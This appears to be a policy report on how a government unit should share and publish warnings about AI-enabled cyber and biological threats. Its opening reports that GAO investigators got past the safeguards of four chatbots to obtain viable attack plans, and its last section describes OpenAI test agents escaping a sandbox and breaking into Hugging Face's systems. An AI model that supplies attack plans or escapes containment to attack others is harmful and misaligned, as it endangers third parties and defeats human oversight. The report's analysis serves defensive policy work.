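A warning can teach attackers something even if it reveals no secret source. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, faced this problem in 2026 when its investigators bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the four to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that each supplied usable information in under 12 hours of testing, and that GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

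GAO published the finding in November but did not disclose the prompts, the methods or which platform had produced each result. Publishing the prompts could have helped someone repeat the work quickly, but withholding them left readers unable to judge how much of each plan came from AI, because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance, so the published result is good evidence that the safeguards can fail but weak evidence of how often they do.

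A unit can reduce this conflict by giving the dangerous details only to people who can fix the problem. Each affected developer would get the prompts that worked on its own model, and other developers would get a general description of the method so that they could test theirs.

Biological warnings need the same treatment, but the people who can help are more numerous and harder to vet. A hospital laboratory may need to know which pathogen to test for, but it doesn't need to know how an attacker could make it more contagious. The unit should include a detail only if a specialist can explain how a recipient could use it to protect people.

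### Trade secrets and oversight

A report may reveal how a developer trains its models or what it plans to sell next year. If a competitor could obtain the report, the developer would lose money and probably write less in the next one. Many reporting schemes therefore exempt companies' reports from freedom of information law.

These exemptions can also hide mistakes by companies or agencies. In the *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress that overclassification and overbroad protection of commercial information obstruct congressional oversight. He warned that government and company secrecy together can prevent independent auditors, and even people harmed by an AI system, from finding out what went wrong.

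One compromise is to require the developer to mark the passages it considers secret and give each an expiry date. A product's existence, for example, usually stops being secret on launch day. Until the dates pass, a legislative committee should still be able to read the full report, because information can be withheld from competitors without being withheld from the legislature.

### User privacy and detection

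People tell AI models about their illnesses, politics and marriages. If developers pass conversations to the government too readily, many innocent people will lose their privacy and some will stop asking for help. But if developers share nothing that identifies anyone, a person planning an attack can split the work between several companies' models without any of the companies noticing.

The unit could begin by checking whether several developers are worried about the same customer, without learning the customer's name. Each developer would use a secret key shared by all the developers to turn the payment details of any seriously suspicious account into a code, then send the unit the code and a short description of the concern. If two companies sent the same code, the unit would ask a court or another legal authority for permission to learn the name. The unit should not hold the key, because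 it could then encode the payment details of anyone it was curious about and look for matches. The method would miss anyone who paid each company with a different card, so it can only supplement the developers' own monitoring.

### Competition law and exchange among developers

Developers already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making private agreements. At regular security meetings, companies could start discussing prices, or large ones could agree on requirements that a smaller competitor can't afford.

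Limiting the agenda to attack methods, abusive accounts and failed safeguards would avoid most of the competition-law risk. Release dates are harder to discuss because competition authorities worry about rivals agreeing to keep products off the market, even though two developers may have a good reason to delay models with the same dangerous ability. The unit should ask each company separately to delay its release, so that neither has to negotiate with the other.

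### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA, is the main legal protection for US companies that share information about cyber threats. It gives them antitrust protection and exempts what they share from disclosure rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, personal information must be removed before sharing, and recent inspectors' reviews found no violations of this requirement.

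The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, says that regulators can't use the shared information against a company in their proceedings (CNAS 2026). It adds that the strongest protection against lawsuits applies to information sent through designated channels at the Department of Homeland Security. An engineer at an AI company who instead calls a friend at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, may therefore have less protection than the company's lawyers expect. A unit should print the address of the protected channel on its reporting form.

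The law has other gaps. WilmerHale notes that the law's liability protection covers monitoring a network but not operating defensive measures on it. The law also covers only cyber threats and does not specifically mention AI. A developer that reports stolen passwords is probably protected, but it should not assume that the law applies when it reports a model's skill with pathogens or a user's questions about them.

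Congress has also let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the law is in force, but only until 11 December. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 in July, mainly because of disputes over Iran and the bill's cost.

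Senator Rand Paul has separately resisted any long renewal that does not bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, but Senator Maggie Hassan is due to take over in the new Congress. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that may include both temporary government funding and the defence bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The bill's text was not yet public, so companies had about a week's notice of whether they would still be protected.

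It is unclear how much damage another lapse would do. Thirty-five business groups told Congress in November that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. Other industry groups wrote in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without it, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share threat information, said in October that he had seen little change in sharing without a long-term extension. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* also describes the effect of the 2025 lapse as limited.

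The business groups have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since their members want protection from lawsuits. But short lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the law ended for good, because companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew it. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal applied retroactively. Companies that already exchange information would probably continue for a while, and those considering it might wait. A founder in another country can avoid the problem by writing the protection into permanent law and covering biological threats from the beginning.

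### Exploiting a flaw or fixing it

Intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy on hostile states and terrorists. If an agency tells the software's maker about a flaw, it may lose its only way to monitor a group that is planning an attack. If it keeps quiet, everyone who uses the software remains vulnerable, including hospitals in its own country.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a security flaw or keep it secret. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board of representatives from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could produce. If they choose disclosure, the government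 should normally tell the maker within seven business days. If they let an agency keep the flaw secret, they review the decision every year. The charter exempts some flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or companies.

Guariglia argues that AI tips this balance decisively towards disclosure. As flaws become easier to find, more people will find the same ones, so a secret flaw loses value sooner. The agency should also lose less by disclosing a flaw, because it can use AI to look for a replacement.

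His historical examples are less convincing on this point. He cites EternalBlue, an attack tool the NSA built around a Windows flaw, but others obtained it through a leak without having to discover the flaw themselves. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock hospital computers in 2017, but many victims had not installed it. The case shows that an agency may fail to keep its tools secret, and that disclosure helps only if people install the fix.

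A simple calculation supports his argument better. If others have a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the chance that they find it within a year is 1 − 0.998^365, or about 52%. Others would then be more likely than not to have found a flaw that the board allowed an agency to keep by the time of its annual review. Reviewing every three months would let the board notice a change sooner, and it should also review the flaw whenever a much stronger model is released.

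The board could also struggle with volume. Its members can debate a few dozen flaws, but AI tools can find thousands. It would make sense to disclose every flaw by default and require an agency to request an exception. Flaws that outsiders report to Gold Eagle should go straight to the maker, and agencies should not be able to request exceptions for them. Researchers will need that assurance because the June executive order gives the NSA a part in running the clearinghouse.

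### The risk of waiting

Even when everyone wants a flaw fixed, they usually keep it secret until a fix is ready, a period called an embargo. The figures here are invented, but they show how to compare the risks.

If attackers have a 2% chance each day of finding the same flaw, the chance that they find it during a 30-day embargo is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. At 5% a day, the chance is 79%. Shortening the embargo to seven days would reduce these risks to 13% and 30%.

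Publication gives the flaw to attackers immediately, so these numbers don't prove that the unit should publish at once. Suppose 1,000 operators use the product and the maker needs 30 days to fix the flaw. If the unit warns them, 600 can protect themselves the same day by disconnecting the product, but 400 can't. One way to measure the danger is to count exposed operator-days, adding one for each day that an operator has no protection while attackers know about the flaw.

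If the unit stays silent and attackers have a 2% chance each day of discovering the flaw, they will know about it for an average of 7.7 of the 30 days. With 1,000 unprotected operators, that is about 7,700 exposed operator-days. If the unit publishes everything, attackers know for all 30 days but only 400 operators are exposed, which is 12,000 operator-days. The unit can also warn operators in confidence. Suppose leaks from that warning raise the attackers' daily chance from 2% to 5%, or from 5% to 10% if it started at 5%.

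| Choice | Exposed operator-days if the daily chance starts at 2% | Exposed operator-days if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent until the fix | 7,700 | 15,100 |
| Warn operators in confidence | 6,000 | 8,600 |
| Publish everything at once | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The confidential warning is best in both cases, even though it leaks, but only if enough operators can act on it. If only 100 of the 1,000 could protect themselves, the warning would produce about 13,600 exposed operator-days at the lower starting rate, far more than silence would. A unit should therefore find a temporary protection before it tells hundreds of people that a flaw exists.

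The calculation treats every day as equally dangerous, but the risk can jump when a developer releases a stronger model. It also leaves out the weeks that many operators will take to install the fix once it appears. The unit and the maker should agree at the start that the embargo ends early if attackers use the flaw or if an unrelated researcher reports it. Such a report would be direct evidence that other people can find the flaw.

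### The NSA's secret threshold

The US government has also classified the test that the NSA's director uses to decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer is therefore not guaranteed to see the reasons for its own result.

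There are good reasons to hide part of the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and the score would no longer measure general ability. The test may contain unfixed flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about hostile states' methods. A developer that knew the exact passing score might adjust its model to finish just below it.

But these reasons mostly concern the questions and the exact score, so the government could still describe the kind of ability it is looking for. OpenAI publishes its definition of a Critical cyber ability without publishing its tests. If the government did the same, a developer could tell halfway through training that its model would probably need a review, and plan the release around that. Without a description, a cautious developer may submit every model, which wastes the testers' time, and a less cautious one can say it didn't know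 its model qualified.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders know that a configuration error affected AISI's Zero Energy test because AISI disclosed it. A similar error in the NSA's test could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and only cleared officials could notice it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the classified process may also let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. If officials raised the threshold just before a favoured company's release, its competitors could not tell.

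The government could fix much of this by publishing a general description of the threshold, the date of each change, and how many models it has examined and how many it has covered. It could also let a few cleared experts from outside the NSA inspect the test each year and publish whether they found it fair.

### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Intelligence services and developers may each hold part of the evidence about a threat, but secrecy can stop them from combining it. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to bring this evidence together, with a permanent two-way classified channel.

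Companies would use the government's intelligence to design tests and safeguards based on what hostile actors are attempting. In return, they would quickly report suspicious behaviour, after removing unnecessary personal details. The center would have its own cleared staff and secure computers, and would test models against classified threats.

Hersman wants it to prioritize chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Intelligence on these threats is often highly classified. She expects a long period in which models get close to dangerous thresholds and nobody is sure whether they have crossed them. Improvising then would be harder than it was with Mythos, because fewer people could see the evidence.

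A presidential memorandum of 5 June created an opportunity for the center Hersman proposes. It directed agencies to build partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, covering threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and data-centre security. Hersman objects that the memorandum focuses on cyber and leaves these partnerships as separate arrangements. The 120 days ended in early October, and the government does not appear to have announced a center like hers.

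Other experts agree that the exchange matters. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, although the interests they declare mostly concern testing, auditing and monitoring tools. The rankings also don't show who should run the exchange.

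Proposals differ on which body should handle information about AI risks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommends making CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. It also recommends preparing a plan for compulsory information sharing in case companies stop volunteering information. A new facility with cleared staff would not compel companies to share. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", a role that an existing office could take. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI-ISAC through which developers and security agencies would exchange threat intelligence.

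Hersman makes a strong case for the channel but a weaker one for a new institution. CAISI's existing agreements and its ability to work in classified environments would let it start sooner, despite its small staff and lack of permanent legal standing. An AI-ISAC would reach more companies, but intelligence agencies would be willing to tell its members less as membership grew. The government could start with a small classified group at CAISI, staffed partly by intelligence agencies, and make it a separate center only if CAISI could not protect or fund it.

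Civil liberties groups would have reason to object to any of these versions. When Guariglia testified in June, before Hersman published her proposal, he warned that AI lets a government combine scattered data into an intimate picture of a person's life without first showing probable cause. Users' conversations are among the most private data that companies hold, and if developers volunteered them to a fusion center, the government might obtain them without the warrant it would need to demand them.

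After the September 2001 attacks, American states and cities set up fusion centers to combine information about terrorism. A 2012 Senate investigation reported that much of the intelligence it examined from the centers was late or of poor quality, and that some of it endangered civil liberties. The analysts had been told to look for anything suspicious, and there were very few terrorists to find. Biological attacks are even rarer, so an early-warning unit under pressure to show results could easily start reporting on biology students.

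Hersman says her center needs strong civil liberties protections. At a minimum, it should take no bulk data from developers and should need legal permission before learning a user's name, except when lives are in immediate danger. It should delete reports that lead nowhere. An inspector from outside the intelligence agencies should be able to read every request the center makes to a company, and the center should publish the number of requests each year. It would also need a rule for sharing warnings with people who lack security clearances. If every report about a pathogen had to include an unclassified version, hospitals and DNA companies could help stop an attack without waiting for a clearance.

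## Judging the evidence and publishing a warning

When an indicator reaches its trigger level, analysts have to work out what caused it, how sure they are and whom to tell. Intelligence services wrote rules for this work, partly in response to their own failures. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress demanded checks on how American analysts express uncertainty. A warning unit can adopt most of these rules without changes.

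### From an indicator to a judgement

Suppose that in one week, eleven water companies report a jump in failed logins to FlowLink, a fictional device that lets engineers control pumps from home. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the government's analysts, wants judgements that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025). A better question for the analyst is therefore "Is one group using AI agents this month to break into water companies through FlowLink?" rather than whether the water sector is under threat, because the answer to that is always yes.

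The analyst then lists rival explanations. The failed logins could come from a hostile campaign, from a security company testing its customers with their permission, or from a faulty update that locks out real engineers. The companies might also be keeping better records after a recent public alert. A jump in failed logins fits all four explanations, so it can't help the analyst choose between them. Attempts that use the names of former employees fit an attacker or a tester much better than a faulty update, and eleven phone calls would settle whether anyone had hired a tester. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American agencies, asks for this comparison particularly when the evidence is uncertain or an unlikely event could do great harm, and both conditions apply to much of a warning unit's work.

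Next, the analyst traces every report back to whoever first saw the evidence. If an ISAC alert, a newspaper article and a message from an allied agency all rest on one security company's blog post, the unit has one source. That source may be out of date, have something to sell or have been deceived. PHIA expects analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, which lets a colleague check where the evidence came from.

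Analysts also have to separate observations from assumptions. In the FlowLink case, nobody has seen an AI agent. The analyst may have inferred one from the speed of the login attempts, but an ordinary program can also make fast attempts. If the assumption is wrong, there may still be a campaign, but the unit would learn little about AI from it.

Finally, the analyst writes down what would change the judgement. Here, finding a fault in FlowLink's update would lower the probability, and an unexplained command to a pump would raise it. Writing this down early makes it harder to explain away awkward evidence later.

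### Words for probability and confidence

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant a chance of about 65%, but the colleagues who had approved the wording gave him figures ranging from 20% to 80%. British and American intelligence agencies now attach a probability range to each such term.

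| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
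| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales sometimes use different terms for the same probability. A 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the American one, so allies who publish a joint warning need to choose one scale and print it in the warning.

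PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends words over exact figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more precise than it is. An analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, estimates that only a tiny percentage used the American scale of probability terms, which he calls restrictive and cumbersome. He thinks the best work often happens in a quick email or phone call to the person who needs the answer. His objection is a good one for conversations, because the listener can ask what "likely" means. Readers of a bulletin can't, so it should print each term with its range, as in "highly likely (80–90%)".

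Probability is the chance that a claim is true, and confidence is how solid the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Assessments of AI will often score badly on the last of these, even when the information is good. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

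### What an alarm is worth

In this invented example, a campaign against water companies is under way in 2% of months. An indicator fires in 90% of those months and in 5% of the others. When it fires, there is about a 27% chance that a campaign is under way, though an analyst might think it almost certain because the indicator sounds accurate.

Out of 1,000 months, 20 would have a campaign, and the indicator would fire in 18 of them. It would also fire in 49 of the 980 quiet months. Only 18 of the 67 alarms would be real, because quiet months are so common that even a small error rate produces most of the alarms. One alarm therefore raises the probability of a campaign from 2% to 27%.

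Suppose a second indicator with the same error rates also fires. If it is independent of the first, it will fire in about 16 of the 18 real cases but in only about 2.5 of the 49 false ones, and the probability rises to 87%. If both indicators rely on the same source, the second was bound to fire once the first did, so the probability stays at 27%.

| Evidence | Probability of a campaign | UK term |
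|---|---|---|
| No information yet | 2% | Remote chance |
| One alarm | 27% | Unlikely |
| Two alarms from the same source | 27% | Unlikely |
| Two independent alarms | 87% | Highly likely |
| One alarm, while an independent indicator stays silent | 4% | Remote chance |

Two organisations that collect evidence separately can still be misled by the same innocent event. For example, a large security exercise might cause failed logins at water companies and also lead an AI developer to report suspicious requests. If the second indicator also gave a false alarm half the times the first did, alarms from both would raise the probability of a real threat only to 40%. Analysts should therefore check whether a single innocent event could have triggered both.

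The answer also depends on the 2% monthly rate of campaigns, which a unit may not know. One alarm means an 8% chance of a campaign if campaigns occur in 0.5% of months, and a 49% chance if they occur in 5%. A cyber team can narrow this range by studying past incidents. A biological team has hardly any to study, so it should show its calculation for several assumed rates and lower its confidence rating accordingly.

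False alarms become more common as a unit adds indicators. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month without a real threat, at least one will go off in 64% of those months. A unit can tolerate that if an alarm leads to an hour of checking, but not if it leads to a press conference.

### Choosing when to warn

A unit should send a warning when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the effort it expects to waste. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the loss from a false alarm, and M the loss that a warning would prevent if the attack is real, minus the effort spent on precautions. The unit should warn when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is true when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

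Suppose the unit can privately alert the 20 water companies most exposed to attack, and each would spend £10,000 checking its systems. A false alert would waste £200,000, while a correct one would prevent £1.8m of damage. The threshold for sending the alert is therefore 10%, so one alarm is enough to justify it.

A public bulletin would reach another 600 operators, who would waste £6m if the warning were wrong. It would prevent only another £4m of damage if the warning were right, because most of these operators are unlikely targets. The threshold for publishing is therefore a 60% chance that the warning is right. Two independent alarms would pass that threshold, but two from the same source would not. An analyst who failed to notice the shared source would publish a warning with a 27% chance of being right.

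The unit has reasons besides money to require stronger evidence for a public bulletin than for a private alert. Recipients of a private alert can answer questions and report what they find, which may turn a weak suspicion into a solid judgement within a day. If the alert is wrong, the unit can correct it with 20 phone calls. A public bulletin may alert the attackers, and operators may stop reading bulletins after several false ones. However, a private alert leaves everyone else unprotected, so the unit should set a time, perhaps the next morning, to reconsider publishing.

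If a missed epidemic would do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold for acting at a probability of about 0.1%. People would soon stop listening to a unit that issued public warnings at that level. The unit should start with actions that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as retesting a sewage sample or phoning a few hospitals, and wait for stronger evidence before taking more disruptive ones.

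### The NCSC's assessment to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, follows the British rules on probability closely, printing the probability scale at the top and using its terms throughout. Its main claim is that AI will almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks.

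Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certain" or "almost certainly". Some are so safe that the reader learns little from them, such as the judgement that poor security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunities. PHIA's standards warn against such truisms. The NCSC took more of a risk further down, judging that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

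That judgement needed review by December 2026, after ARTEX agents had carried out most stages of real intrusions and two models had solved AISI's hardest range. An "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten, so one confirmed case would not prove the NCSC wrong. People could also dispute whether a case counted, because the assessment doesn't define an "advanced" attack. The NCSC separately warned that technical surprise was likely. A low confidence rating on the automation judgement would have shown readers that this warning applied to it, but the assessment has no confidence ratings.

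The assessment also gives readers little evidence. The NCSC lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open material, but doesn't say which sources support which judgements. One of the few facts readers can check is that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days. The assessment builds on *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published in January 2024, but the NCSC doesn't say which judgements changed between the two.

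The NCSC assessment gives only brief advice. It refers organisations to the NCSC's guidance on deploying AI securely and tells them to keep AI systems, and the software these depend on, up to date. An assessment written to inform policy can reasonably leave detailed instructions to other publications.

The assessment's careful wording soon changed as others repeated it. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks, which made that judgement sound more certain than it was in the assessment. Tech Monitor, which quoted him, reported that AI tools would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, where the NCSC had written "almost certainly".

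News reports can change the probability stated in a warning. In June 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, lectured at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in critical infrastructure. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) kept that wording. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* changed it to "will likely be used", and a report carried by Newswav changed it to "will be used". On the British scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, while "will be used" implies certainty. A unit can't control what others write, but it can give ministers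 and reporters a one-sentence version that includes the percentage.

### AISI's measurements

AISI's May 2026 post on the speed of AI cyber progress takes almost the opposite approach to the NCSC's assessment. It shows its evidence but uses no probability words or confidence ratings. AISI claims that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling over months, not years. It publishes the estimates, explains how it timed the tasks and lists reasons the numbers could be wrong.

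AISI also checked its 4.7-month doubling time against results from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering, and calculated that METR's data implied 4.2 months. The agreement is encouraging because the tasks are different, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Both organisations convert a model's success rate into the time that human experts need, and they test many of the same models. If that method exaggerates progress, it may do so in both sets of results.

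In the post, AISI is unusually clear about the limits of its evidence. It says it can't tell from its data how fast progress will continue, when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities work against defended systems. It also says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. These limits make its claim narrower than a forecast of attacks and easier to defend.

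In its May post, AISI warns that the danger is growing and advises investing in strong basic security now, but it leaves the detail to the NCSC. Its April evaluation of Mythos Preview was more specific and recommended regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging.

AISI's caveats reached at least some readers through Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which quoted them with the conclusion. In April, The Record had already described AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview as "more measured" than officials' warnings about the model. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics still doubted Mythos was a great leap, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but AISI had measured what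 the models could do and made no such prediction.

### The Five Eyes statement

*The AI shift in cyber risk*, dated 22 June 2026, is a three-page call to action for business leaders from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. The heads of CISA and five cyber defence bodies that belong to signals intelligence agencies signed it. They wrote that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and "fundamentally" transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

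The agencies did not specify what would happen within months, and reporters interpreted this differently. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took it to mean that people could use powerful models for attacks within that time. CyberScoop thought the agencies expected advanced hacking models to become publicly available. According to The Decoder, the Guardian wrote of models capable of taking down governments and businesses, which goes well beyond the agencies' text. Near the end of that text, the agencies claimed more modestly that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

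These are different forecasts, and a reader could not test any of them against the statement because it contains no probability, confidence level or defined event. A judgement that met PHIA's standard might read: "It is highly likely (80–90%) that by 30 June 2027 at least one of our countries will confirm an attack in which AI carried out every stage after a person chose the target." The wording and probability are invented, but readers could check in July 2027 whether the event had happened.

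The agencies cited no evidence either, although they could have linked to AISI's measurements without revealing any secrets. AISI had published these only a month before, with the same contrast between months and years. The agencies also didn't explain how their view had changed. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reported Horne's view that AI was not yet a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more weaknesses and "not finding new attacks". Horne later signed the statement. He may have seen new evidence or thought the two positions compatible, but the public can't tell which.

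The three-page statement could have included a paragraph of evidence, though a statement for executives doesn't need all the supporting detail of an intelligence assessment. Its six signatures probably drew attention that a technical post could not have.

Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, called the agencies' statement "light on details" and observed that it mostly restated core security advice. The agencies told leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit who can log in and rehearse for incidents. They also recommended using AI for defence.

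The agencies anticipated the complaint, writing that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Five days earlier, Horne said in his RUSI lecture that far too many serious incidents were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise calls effective security controls the best defence as AI finds more flaws. Their position is well supported, since most incidents at large British organisations begin through familiar routes, most organisations leave known flaws unpatched, and new advice would not help a company that hasn't followed the existing advice.

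Familiar advice also needs less evidence under the threshold calculation. Faster patching is useful even if the forecast about AI is wrong, so the agencies could recommend it on fairly weak evidence. Replacing old equipment can cost a hospital millions, so recommending that would require stronger evidence. The hospital's board would want to know how likely an attack is and which machines to replace first, and the statement doesn't cover either.

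"Urgent" would also have been clearer with a date. Satter notes that CISA had introduced a three-day deadline for federal agencies that same month, citing AI. Private companies could have used that deadline as a benchmark.

The statement seems least useful to small firms. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney called its message "really stark" and said small and medium-sized businesses that had spent too little on security would be "like sitting ducks", according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. The agencies addressed boards and executives who have cyber teams to empower, but a firm of ten people doesn't have a cyber team.

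### A one-page bulletin

A unit can combine the NCSC's scale, AISI's openness about evidence and the Five Eyes agencies' plain call for action on a single page. The template below shows a warning for the invented FlowLink case after two independent indicators have fired. The review date is important because an operator who has disconnected a system needs to know when the unit will decide whether it is safe to reconnect. The unit should publish the result of each review even if nothing has changed.

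| Part of the bulletin | What to write | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One testable sentence with a timeframe, then the main evidence and any change from the last bulletin | "One group is using AI agents this month to try to break into water companies through FlowLink. Two independent sources detected signs of this. It is our first warning on the subject." |
| Probability | The term and its range, then the confidence level in a separate sentence with the reason for it | "This is highly likely (80–90%). Our confidence is moderate, because we have few past campaigns for comparison." |
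| Who is affected | Products, versions and types of organisation, and who can ignore the warning | "You are affected if you use FlowLink 2.0 or 2.1 with an internet connection. Version 2.2 does not have the flaw. We have no evidence of any danger to drinking water." |
| What to do | Steps in order, with deadlines and a telephone number | "Disconnect remote access today and operate the pumps on site. Install version 2.2 by Friday. If you find a login you do not recognise, call us before you restart the device." |
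| What is withheld and why | The kind of information left out, the reason, and when it may appear | "We have left out how one source detected the group, because the group could use this to hide. We plan to publish the network addresses it uses on 10 March." |
| Next review | A date, and the evidence that would change the judgement sooner | "We will review this warning by noon on 17 March. We will raise the probability if anyone finds an unexplained command to a pump, and lower it if FlowLink's maker traces the failed logins to a faulty update." |

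## Responding to a fast-moving incident

A unit has to investigate an attack while helping to stop it. Waiting for certainty may let the attacker reach more victims, but acting on a false report may lead a hospital to shut down a service unnecessarily. A written procedure lets staff decide beforehand how much they need to know before taking each step.

### CISA's 2025 playbook

The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025, is an obvious model. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. According to CISA, the playbook guides partners on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. It also explains the legal protections for sharing and what CISA will do with the information.

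A new unit can borrow those parts, but it needs its own rules on who leads the response, who can ask for a shutdown and when ministers are told. It should also account for changes since then, including the lapses in the 2015 information-sharing law, CISA's staff losses and Gold Eagle's separate route for reporting software flaws. CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition.

The playbook's focus on AI systems is also a problem. In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI systems were the intruders, and one broke into an ordinary government website. Staff who run such a website would have little reason to consult an AI playbook after a break-in.

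### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the main dates.

| Date | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
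| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI had not identified its agents as the attackers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public knew about the breach, but OpenAI had still not made the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | OpenAI knew the likely source |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports | Outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with independent ones |

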